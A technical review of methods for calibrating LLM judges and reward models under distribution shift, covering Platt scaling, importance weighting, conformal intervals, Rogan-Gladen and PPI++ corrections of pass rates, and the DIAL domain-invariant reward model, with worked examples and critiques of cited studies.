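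A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so a team that accepts every answer scored at least 0.5 accepts the same answers as before. Platt scaling can change these decisions. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on all tasks except the deployment task, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. They report that the average cost of the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 when declining an answer costs 0.5. If accepting a wrong answer costs 1, the average cost of accepting 37% of answers can be at most 0.685. Either they used a higher cost for wrong acceptances or the published figure contains an error.

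### Small models, stated confidence and proxy labels

The two answering models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about judging answers from strong models. The judges also had a reference answer, which deployment data usually lack. The judges saw at most the first 300 characters of each answer, but the labels for code came from unit tests, which presumably ran the whole program.

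The scores are verbalised confidence, meaning the judge writes its probability as text. One judge failed to produce a readable number for 21% of items, and the researchers gave these a score of 0.5. Excluding these items changed the average results by no more than 0.008. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made the overall failure rate vary between 2% and 11%. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead estimates confidence from a judge's internal activations with simple linear classifiers and reports better calibration, including on unseen tasks. But these estimates were conservative and did worse than other methods on easier data sets.

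Two of the tasks, SAMSum and TruthfulQA, have proxy labels that no person checked. The researchers measured how many words each answer shared with a reference and used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to label borderline cases. This model is from the same family and size class as the main answering model. It produced 65% of the SAMSum labels, and a rule based on word overlap alone agreed with only 32.5% of the final labels.

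### Why weighting changed nothing

With the Qwen answers, Platt scaling had an average Brier score of 0.362 both with and without importance weights. This could mean that the weights were wrong, that the deployment inputs had no counterparts in development, or that the relation between inputs and labels had changed. The small number of items could also explain it.

To test whether the implementation was at fault, Afrin and Shihab simulated shifts of known types using records from their twelve open judges. The correction in the table is importance weighting, except under label shift, where the estimated correction is EM and the exact correction uses the true label frequencies.

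| Simulated shift | Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The researchers designed the strong covariate shift so that weighting would matter. Answers with low scores were correct 75% of the time, and those with high scores 25%. Most answers in the development data had high scores, while most in the deployment data had low scores. They did not allow Platt scaling to reverse the order of the scores, so it could do no better than give all answers about the same probability. The weights changed this probability from one that suited the development data to one that suited the deployment data. Under the mild shift, Platt scaling could fit the relation between score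 and correctness without the weights, so they did not help.

The implementation therefore works, at least in simulation, so the cause must lie in the real tasks or how the researchers represented them. Their classifier read only the words and two-word phrases in the questions. It separated development from deployment questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Yet the weights were nearly uniform, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24.

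These two results are consistent. If the classifier easily recognises every development question, it gives them all a similarly low probability of coming from deployment, say 0.1. With 24 development and 16 deployment questions, each weight is then about 0.17. The researchers clipped the largest weights and rescaled them all to average 1, so every weight ended up near 1, as if the questions were unweighted. The high effective sample size shows only that the weights are nearly equal, which can happen because the data sets are alike or because no development question resembles deployment more than any other.

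If the weights were exact, their average would differ between these cases before rescaling, but rescaling hides the difference. The average is 1 when the development data covers every kind of deployment input, as in the chat-and-code example (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1). It is 0 when the two sets have nothing in common, because every weight is 0.

Classifiers also estimate weights poorly when data sets lie far apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives the example of two bell curves with little overlap. A finite sample from them can be perfectly separable, and the classifier's fitted slope then grows without limit even though the true slope is moderate. Afrin and Shihab penalised large coefficients, which prevents this but makes the weights more uniform. More data may not help much. In the experiments of *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), reducing the error by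 a constant amount required multiplying the sample size.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same pattern with entire responses. They reweighted stored responses from one chat system to estimate how well other systems would do on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the reference labels. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the data, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly. The stored responses contained too little of what the other systems typically write. For systems that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the stored responses fell in the region that holds 90% of the new system's responses, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70%. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a judge calibrated on a few labels ranked 94% of the pairs correctly.

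These results don't show that weighting fails when only the mix of inputs changes, as in the chat-and-code example, where both data sets contain both types of answer. In the transfers, a whole new task replaced the old one.

The poor results of the EM correction are harder to interpret. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the differences between tasks are not label shift, which is plausible. But the correction used only 16 unlabelled scores, after a Platt fit on 24 labels, so some of the harm may be noise. In the simulation, with 200 labelled items and the type of shift it is designed for, it still achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

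### A certificate that can only reject

A team might try to use the accuracy gap to predict whether recalibration will fail. This gap is the difference between the share of correct answers in development and the share in deployment. "Accuracy" here refers to the answers, not the judge's verdicts, and measuring the gap requires deployment labels.

The gap has some value as a warning because calibration error is at least the difference between the average score and the overall share of correct answers. Calibration error, in this study, is the average distance between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers with that score. Suppose the scores average 0.84 in development, where 84% of answers are correct, and 0.74 in deployment, where 50% are correct. The calibration error in deployment is then at least 0.24, the gap of 0.34 minus the 0.10 drop in the average score.

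A gap of zero, however, does not rule out calibration error. Suppose that half of all answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and that both scores are calibrated in development. If 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring answers are correct in deployment, half of all answers are still correct, but the calibration error is 0.5.

The gap's correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 in the main transfers, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 with the Llama answers. The Brier score of the judge's original scores on the 16 deployment labels better predicted how well recalibrated scores would do, and it worked for both answering models.

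Afrin and Shihab use the inequality to construct a certificate of failure. They estimate each quantity from samples and subtract a margin for sampling error. If the result still exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.10, they reject the recalibration with 95% confidence. A recalibration that is not rejected may still be bad.

The margin is 4ε for development plus 2ε for deployment, where ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ)/(2n)). Here n is the number of labels in the relevant data set, K is the number of recalibration methods tested (six in the study), and δ is the permitted probability of error, 0.05. With 16 labels in each data set, the margin is 2.67. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the certificate can never reject anything, and it rejected nothing in 2,688 checks on real data. With 1,024 labels in each data set, the margin is still 0.33.

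The certificate's power is the share of bad recalibrations it rejects. On simulated populations in which nearly all recalibrations exceeded the tolerance, its power was zero with up to 256 labels, 0.02 with 512 and 0.13 with 1,024, the largest sample.

This figure understates what 1,024 deployment labels can do. A team that has them can directly compare the average score in deployment with the share of correct answers there. This test is valid by the first inequality, with a margin of only 2ε, or 0.11. It rejects every recalibration that the gap-based certificate rejects, because the gap-based bound is a weaker version of the same inequality. The low power therefore comes partly from starting with the accuracy gap. A later section discusses how many labels a safety decision needs.

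### Intervals instead of single scores

A team can also attach an interval to each score, wide enough to contain the true rating in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction does this by measuring how far the judge's scores were from trusted ratings on labelled data, then using the 90th percentile of these errors as the margin for new answers. The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, but the labelled and new answers must come from the same distribution.

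*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends conformal prediction by giving each labelled error an importance weight. Suppose a judge is off by 0.1 on every chat reply, by 0.2 on 60% of the code and by 0.5 on the other 40%. If code makes up 20% of the labelled data, a margin of 0.2 covers 92% of those answers. If it makes up 70% of the deployment data, the same margin covers only 72%. Weighting the errors to match deployment raises their 90th percentile to 0.5, and a margin of that size covers all the deployment answers.

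The new answer also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If this weight is more than 10% of the total, the interval covers the entire scale. This is appropriate for an answer unlike any in the development data, but clipping large weights can weaken this safeguard.

The 90% is an average over all answers, so coverage could be 97% for chat and 87% for code. It is also an average over the labelled samples a team might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the coverage a team gets from the one sample it has. In one of its examples, a rare group has a weight of 21, and bounds based on the largest weight treat the labelled sample as if it were 21 times smaller. *CS-WCP* (2026), a related paper on conformal methods for judges, warns that high coverage does not make the judge accurate. A very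 wide interval is correct but useless, and should lead the team to withhold a verdict.

Weighted intervals have the same overlap problem as weighted recalibration. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, attributes the problem to "information overload", meaning that texts differ in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with the judge's errors. Its method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), reduces each input to a few features that help explain those errors, then calculates the weights from these features alone. The abstract reports coverage closer to the target than that of competing methods when the judged model, the way it responds or the topic changes.

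*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted version to train a language model on unlabelled answers. A judge rates each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on five features: whether the judge can verify the answer, whether the reasoning supports it, whether it meets the task's requirements, and two measures of its agreement with other answers to the same question. These ratings have only 243 possible combinations, so development and deployment data are much more likely to overlap than in the space of all texts. A separate model predicts the true reward from the features, and weighted conformal prediction supplies the interval.

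This works only if answers with the same features are equally likely to be correct in both data sets. Leaving details out of the features makes overlap more likely but can break this assumption. The judge in the first example of this section is right about 95% of chat replies and 70% of code. If the features recorded its verdict but not whether the answer was code, answers with the same features would get more wrong verdicts in deployment, and the weights would not correct for this. The team can't tell from unlabelled data which details are safe to leave out.

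Lee and colleagues measured coverage, or how often the intervals contained the true reward, on a toy task in which a small model picked the right word from a list. For a target of 90%, average coverage was between 93% and 94% across the training methods, with intervals about 0.4 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The task used no language-model judge, because its features were properties of the words, such as how common they are. On real reasoning problems, the researchers measured the trained model's accuracy, which depends on much more than coverage.

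## Correcting a judge's pass rate with error rates measured in development

Sometimes a team only needs to know what share of answers are harmful, or correct, rather than a better score for each answer. If it has a judge's verdict on every answer and knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can estimate the true share of positives from the share the judge marks positive. Epidemiologists have corrected the results of imperfect medical tests this way since Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978.

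Let θ be the true share of positives and p the share the judge marks positive. The judge marks two groups. Real positives that it catches make up sensitivity × θ of all outputs, and false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Adding them gives

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

where J is Youden's J. Solving for θ, with J written out, gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

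If J is 0, the judge is equally likely to mark an output positive whether or not it truly is, so p contains no information about θ and the formula divides by zero.

### A rare harm

Suppose a safety judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on development data, and flags 600 of 10,000 deployment outputs. The estimated share of harmful outputs is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 1.2%, which is about 118 outputs. The judge flags about 106 of these, so the other 494 flags are false alarms and fewer than one flag in five is correct.

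Because nearly all the flags are false alarms, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity in deployment is 0.97, the true share is 3.4%, almost three times the estimate. A specificity of 0.93 gives −1.2%, which is impossible. A judge with that specificity would flag 7% of outputs even if none were harmful, so a flag rate of 6% rules it out, apart from sampling error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* cuts its confidence intervals off at 0 and 1. A team that did the same with a negative estimate would report that nothing was harmful and miss the evidence that its error rates are wrong.

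Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate would rise only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

### Dividing by J

When the true share of positives rises by one point, the judge's flag rate rises by only J points. The formula reverses this by dividing by J, which also enlarges any error in the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting bias for a team that uses error rates from the wrong data:

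bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J.

Each change is the real rate minus the rate the team used, and J is calculated from the rates the team used. In the example, a real specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 gives a bias of −(0.966 × 0.02)/0.85, or −2.3 points, which matches the difference between 1.2% and 3.4%, allowing for rounding. With a J of 0.2, the same error in specificity would cause a bias of nearly 10 points.

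Sampling error grows too, because the variance of the estimate contains a factor of 1/J². Suppose the team measured the judge's error rates on 1,000 labelled outputs, about 12 of them harmful. The standard error of the 1.2% estimate is then about 0.8 percentage points, no matter how many deployment outputs the judge scores. If the team instead labelled 1,000 random deployment outputs and counted the harmful ones, the standard error would be 0.3 points.

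*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares these two uses of a fixed number of labels. Its result implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity gives the more precise estimate only if J is above 0.71 and positives are neither very rare nor very common. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The strongest argument for the correction is therefore usually that the team cannot get deployment labels. In that case, the corrected estimate is reliable only if the development error rates still hold in deployment.

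### When the error rates carry over

The correction tolerates a change in the share of positives if the judge's verdict depends only on the true label, and in the same way in both data sets. This is the label shift assumption applied to the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* supports the claim with an argument and a simulation. The simulation fixes the true accuracy in deployment at 50% and varies it in development from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased throughout, while three other estimators that use the development labels do not. (The estimator is exactly unbiased only when the error rates are known. Estimating them from a few labels adds some bias, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.)

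The paper's defence of the assumption is weak. It points out that teams normally use the same judge and prompt on both data sets, but a judge's error rates also depend on the text it reads. In the style experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged only 39% of the replies rewritten as stories, although half were harmful. Correcting that figure with the classifier's sensitivity (0.88) and specificity (0.78) on the original replies gives (0.39 + 0.78 − 1)/0.66, or 26%, which is even further from the true 50%.

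The chat-and-code judge from the first section shows the same problem. It passes 70% of answers in deployment, from which the correction estimates that 56% are correct. This estimate is right under label shift. Under covariate shift, 81% are correct, so the uncorrected pass rate is closer to the true share than the corrected estimate is.

The paper acknowledges that length, style or prompt type may affect the judge differently in the two data sets. It suggests measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate, and then combining the results. This helps if the judge is informative within each group. It doesn't help with the chat-and-code judge, which gives all answers of one type the same verdict, so its J is 0 for each type and the pass rates can't be corrected.

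### A confident comparison with the wrong sign

Comparing two models is riskier than scoring one. A team that has labels for an established model may reuse the judge's error rates on that model for a new one. The estimated difference between the models is then the difference between their pass rates, divided by J. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the estimate treats the resulting gap in pass rates as a difference in quality, and dividing by J enlarges it.

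Fiedler first simulated this with a model B that is 5 points more accurate than model A. In one set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for B than for A. The 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 for A and up to 0.3 higher for B. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts and gave less reliable intervals.

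These simulations are fairly lenient because sensitivity and specificity are always equal. When both rise together, their effects on the bias partly cancel.

Fiedler then used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one.

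In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's (76.6% against 71.8%). The table shows the estimated differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
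| Separate corrections, labels for both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Both judges favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction increased the error while its intervals stayed far from zero. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity between the two models' answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction assumed that the judge would accept nearly every correct answer from Gemma 3 too, so it counted many of the rejected correct answers as wrong. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, compared with 70% from the raw verdicts.

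Separate error rates avoid this mistake, but their intervals are too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers (interval −0.06 to 0.25), compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 as the judge, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers (0.03 to 0.34) and 0.53 for Qwen's.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between models, with intervals. In biology, the differences of −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) and −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, both intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6) with one judge and 5.7 (1.0 to 10.6) with the other. The two models were actually nearly tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in J near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

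The bias formula also shows that a corrected pass rate can be biased even when J doesn't change. If sensitivity falls by 10 points and specificity rises by 10, the bias is −10 points divided by J. Something similar happened when Mistral Large judged the engineering questions. Its specificity was 15.9 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (7.3 to 24.5), and its sensitivity was about 5.5 points higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the real lead was 1.2. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

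Raw verdicts can also give nearly the right gap between two models by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but it had overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points and the errors cancelled.

### Random labels from deployment

Prediction-powered inference starts from a different position: the team has a few labels from the population it wants to measure. Its refined form, PPI++, uses this formula:

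estimate = (share of positives among labelled outputs) + λ × (judge's flag rate on unlabelled outputs − its flag rate on labelled outputs).

Suppose a team labels 500 random deployment outputs and finds 8 harmful ones, or 1.6%. The judge flags 6.6% of these 500 but 6.0% of the rest, which suggests the sample contains slightly too many harmful outputs. With λ = 0.18, the estimate falls to 1.6% + 0.18 × (6.0% − 6.6%), or 1.5%.

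The team chooses λ to minimise the variance. For the judge in the rare-harm example, the best value is about 0.18, which reduces the variance by about 15% compared with ignoring the judge. The original version of prediction-powered inference fixes λ at 1. With this judge, that would make the variance about four times as large as ignoring it, because its many false alarms add noise. As J approaches zero, PPI++ gives the judge less weight and relies more on the labels, so a poor judge barely worsens the estimate.

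This only works if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the population. Suppose the labels come from development data in which 10% of outputs are harmful, and the judge has the same error rates there as in deployment. The judge flags 13.5% of the development outputs and 6% of the deployment outputs. The λ that minimises variance in development is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 10% − 0.65 × 7.5%, or 5.1%. The true share is 1.2%, which is the estimate we get by setting λ to 1/J, or 1.18. Fiedler proves that with labels from another population, λ must equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, and PPI++ then becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The division by J therefore comes from reusing error rates across populations, and changing the formula does not avoid it.

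When the labelled examples are a random sample of the data, PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan-Gladen. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples with yes/no verdicts, PPI++ has the lowest possible variance and Rogan-Gladen has a higher variance than even the original PPI. They tested PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen.

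Even the narrower intervals don't show that the judges helped. The usual formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone. The judges' J was only between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little information. Chen and colleagues leave covariate shift and label shift to future work.

In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its true lead of 4.8 points, giving 14.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge (5.9 to 23.7) and 13.7 with Gemma 4 (4.2 to 22.4). Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals, but both then excluded the true lead. All these estimates used labels from the same third of the questions, so one unlucky split may have shifted them all in the same direction.

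### Calibrating the score instead of the verdict

Turning a judge's score into a yes/no verdict discards information, so Causal Judge Evaluation, Landesberg and Narayan's framework, uses the score itself. A team using it labels a small sample of responses and fits a non-decreasing curve that gives the average label for each judge score. The curve can also account for response length, since judges often favour long responses. The team then runs the judge on fresh responses from the system it wants to evaluate, converts each score with the curve, and averages the results.

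Landesberg and Narayan compared continuous calibration with Rogan-Gladen on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When development and deployment had the same share of positive labels, the root mean squared error (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.009 for continuous calibration and 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. In a separate comparison on three systems with different response styles, the errors were 0.004 and 0.061 respectively, and the intervals from continuous calibration were nine times narrower. The judge's J averaged 0.41 in that comparison, so Rogan-Gladen multiplied its errors by about 2.4.

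The ranking reversed when Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in development but kept it at about 51% in deployment. Continuous calibration's estimate was 0.14 too low with 30% positive labels in development and 0.14 too high with 70%. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. They acknowledge this as an advantage of Rogan-Gladen, the older method, when a team cannot control the share of positive labels in its development data.

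The two methods fail in opposite situations because they make different assumptions. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge passes outputs with a given true label at the same rate as in development. Continuous calibration assumes that outputs with a given score are, at least on average, as likely to be positive as in development. For the chat-and-code judge, continuous calibration averages the scores and gives 81%, which is correct under covariate shift, while Rogan-Gladen gives 56%, which is correct under label shift. Choosing a method therefore means choosing an assumption about the shift, and knowing which method has the smaller error without shift does not help with that choice.

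Landesberg and Narayan offer a test of whether a calibration transfers. For each new system or time period, the team labels a random sample of outputs, ideally 50 to 200, and subtracts the calibrated score from each label. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the calibration is biased for that system or period, and the team should either recalibrate with new labels or not report an absolute figure.

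A calibration fitted on responses from Llama 3.3 70B passed when tested on three of four other configurations: the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on the fourth, a system designed to give unhelpful answers, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated scores still correctly ranked that system last. In a separate test on code, calibrated scores also failed, by 0.065, when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs.

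The reference labels for the four configurations came from GPT-5, so a pass shows that the calibrated judge agreed on average with GPT-5, not with people. The judge can also pass while making errors that cancel out, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones. Fifty labels are too few for rare harms. On average, they would include 0.6 harmful outputs if the true share were 1.2% and 1.7 if it were 3.4%, so the test would usually miss the difference.

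### Which checks need deployment labels

Several checks need only development labels and the judge's output in deployment. They can expose a problem, but passing them does not show that the correction is valid.

| Check | Deployment labels needed? | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| J in development | No | The correction will greatly enlarge any error |
| Flag rate below 1 − specificity, or above sensitivity | No | The development error rates cannot both hold in deployment |
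| More than 5% of scores outside the range seen in development | No | The calibration curve has to extrapolate |
| Rogan-Gladen and continuous calibration disagree by more than sampling error | No | At least one method's assumption is false |
| Sensitivity, specificity and J in deployment | Yes, for positives and negatives | The error rates have changed |
| Average difference between labels and calibrated scores | Yes, from a random sample | The calibrated average is biased |

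The 5% limit for scores outside the development range comes from Landesberg and Narayan. Fiedler's comparison of J between models belongs in the second group because it needs labels for each model's answers. If those labels come from development, they show whether the judge treats the two models alike there, but not whether its error rates on either model's answers hold in deployment.

When a harm is rare, even the checks that use deployment labels need a lot of them. If the true share of harmful outputs is 1.2%, a random sample of 200 contains about two, which is too few to measure sensitivity. Specificity can be estimated from the other 198, but with a standard error of about 0.015, which is too large to distinguish 0.95 from 0.97 reliably. In the example, that difference nearly triples the estimated share of harmful outputs. A later section replaces the single estimate with a range.

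## Training a reward model on labelled and unlabelled domains together

The corrections in the last two sections change how a team uses an evaluator's scores but leave the evaluator unchanged. A team can also retrain the evaluator on unlabelled deployment data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a way to do this for reward models, called DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). DIAL uses labelled preferences in one domain, such as English answers, and unlabelled text in another, such as Korean answers. It trains the reward model to represent both kinds of text alike, in the hope that what the model learns from the English preferences will also apply to Korean. DIAL tries to create this similarity within the model, while importance weighting needs development data that already resemble deployment data.

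### One language model with two heads

DIAL takes a small language model, Gemma-2b, and removes the final layer, which normally predicts the next word. Given a prompt x and an answer y, the model then produces an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the text. DIAL adds two small components, called heads, that each turn the embedding into a single number.

The reward head outputs the reward r(x, y). It learns from labelled pairs, each with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. The preference loss for a pair is

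−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ converts the difference in rewards into the probability that a person prefers y⁺. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer's reward is 4 higher, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02.

The critic head estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, which is the smallest average distance that the embeddings from one domain would have to move to match those from the other. This equals the largest gap between a critic's average scores in the two domains, as long as the critic's score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between embeddings. DIAL therefore trains the critic to maximize this gap, with a penalty that keeps the critic's slope close to 1.

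Training repeats three steps:

1. With the language model fixed, the critic head learns to widen the gap between its average scores.
2. With the critic fixed, the language model changes its embeddings to narrow the gap.
3. The reward head and the language model reduce the preference loss on the labelled pairs.

The adversarial part comes from *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017), which used it for image and text sentiment classifiers. Earlier methods used a classifier that predicts which domain an embedding came from. If its predictions are perfect, it gives the model almost no gradient to learn from, while the Wasserstein distance still provides a useful one.

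Matching the domains does not guarantee that the rewards transfer. Suppose an embedding is one number, with the worse English answers at 0, the better ones at 1 and all Korean answers at 5. The Wasserstein distance is 4.5, and every Korean answer gets the same reward. To bring the distance to zero, the language model has to move half of the Korean answers to 0 and half to 1. The English preferences carry over correctly if the better Korean answers move to 1, but the distance is also zero if they move to 0, and then the reward model gets every Korean pair wrong.

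Neither the critic nor the preference loss distinguishes between these outcomes. The result depends on which arrangement is easiest for the language model to learn, and that probably depends on what it has already learned about both languages. In Wu and Choudhury's plots for Korean legal questions, the better Korean answers do end up near the better English ones. Checking this requires Korean labels, which the researchers had but a team using DIAL would not.

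### Four experiments

The first experiment used Reddit questions with pairs of answers that people had ranked. Wu and Choudhury trained on English preferences from three forums and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In the second experiment, a language model rewrote posts from the same forums in formal English. The rewritten posts served as clean development data and the originals as noisy deployment data.

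The third used ten labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled texts from CValues, a safety dataset. The fourth used short fragments of student essays for training and whole essays of 200 to 600 words for testing.

The table gives accuracy on pairs for the first three experiments. For the essays, it gives the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the order of the essays by reward matches their order by human score. Where the paper gives no average over forums or languages, the average in the table is calculated from the paper's rounded results.

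| Training | Translation | Noisy text | Ten labels | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted language model) | 0.561 | 0.553 | 0.629 | 0.394 |
| Development preferences only | 0.621 | 0.671 | 0.845 | 0.508 |
| Same, plus generating the preferred development answers | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.748 | 0.562 |
| Same, plus predicting the next word in deployment text | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.558 |
| DIAL | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.920 | 0.556 |
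| Deployment preferences (oracle) | 0.659 | 0.727 | 0.999 | 0.855 |
| Both sets of preferences (oracle) | 0.679 | 0.733 | – | 0.857 |

The oracles are trained on labels that are not available to DIAL. On translated text, DIAL did about as well as an oracle trained on deployment preferences, and it did better than a reward model trained only on development preferences in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language.

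The Korean test is favourable, however, because its preferences come from people who ranked the English originals. Apart from translation errors, the better answer is therefore the same in both languages. Korean speakers who judge answers written in Korean might prefer different ones. The noisy-text experiment is favourable for the same reason, since rewriting a post in formal English should rarely change which answer people prefer.

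The third experiment shows that unlabelled data can help when labels are very scarce, but it doesn't test adaptation to a new domain, because the ten labelled examples and the test data come from the same dataset. The gain depended on which ten examples the researchers drew. Accuracy rose by about 9 or 10 points on two of the three draws, but on the other it rose from 0.820 to 0.852, with a standard error of 0.042.

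The essays are the hardest test and the closest to a safety team's problem of using labels for simple cases to evaluate complex ones. DIAL closed only 14% of the gap between training on development preferences and training on deployment preferences. Two baselines had slightly higher rank correlations, although the differences are well within the noise. One of them, which also learns to generate the preferred development answers, uses no deployment data. DIAL had the highest Pearson correlation of the methods without deployment labels, but this lead was also small (0.577 against 0.567 for both of these baselines).

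Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL on a shift caused by training. When a language model learns from a reward model, its answers gradually become less like those the reward model was trained on. They used prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each round of training, they adapted the reward model to the language model's latest answers. The language model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified each answer as complying or refusing, so this result also depends on an evaluator.

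### Fruit, vegetables and the wrong rule

A reward model can learn a rule that works in development for the wrong reason. To study this, Wu and Choudhury made lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another, and trained reward models to pick the odd one out. A model that sees only lists of four desserts and one other food can learn to prefer whatever is not a dessert, a rule that doesn't identify the odd one out when the other four foods are sauces.

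Across 20 combinations of development and deployment categories, models trained only on development labels were right 32% of the time on average, and models trained with DIAL were right 56% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. DIAL did better in all 20 combinations, so the unlabelled lists helped, but the DIAL models still made many mistakes on a task that is trivial for people.

The researchers describe a case in which DIAL could fail completely. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out, and every development list contains four fruits and a vegetable, while every deployment list contains four vegetables and a fruit. The rule "not fruit" is always right in development but always wrong in deployment, where it ranks all four vegetables above the fruit. The model could match the embeddings of the two domains and still use this rule.

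Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied unlabelled data, which would push the model to represent whether an item fits its list instead of which category it belongs to. This advice is reasonable for food lists, where the misleading feature is obvious, but a team with unlabelled safety data may not know which feature is misleading its reward model, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

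### An error bound that omits the true preferences

Wu and Choudhury also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let f be the true preference function, which gives each answer the score it deserves. The error of a reward model r is the average of σ(r(worse answer) − r(better answer)), where f determines which answer is better. This is the average probability that r assigns to the wrong preference. The theorem states that

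deployment error ≤ development error + (K/2) × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the prompts and answers in the two domains. K limits how sharply r can change: two inputs a distance d apart can differ in reward by at most K × d.

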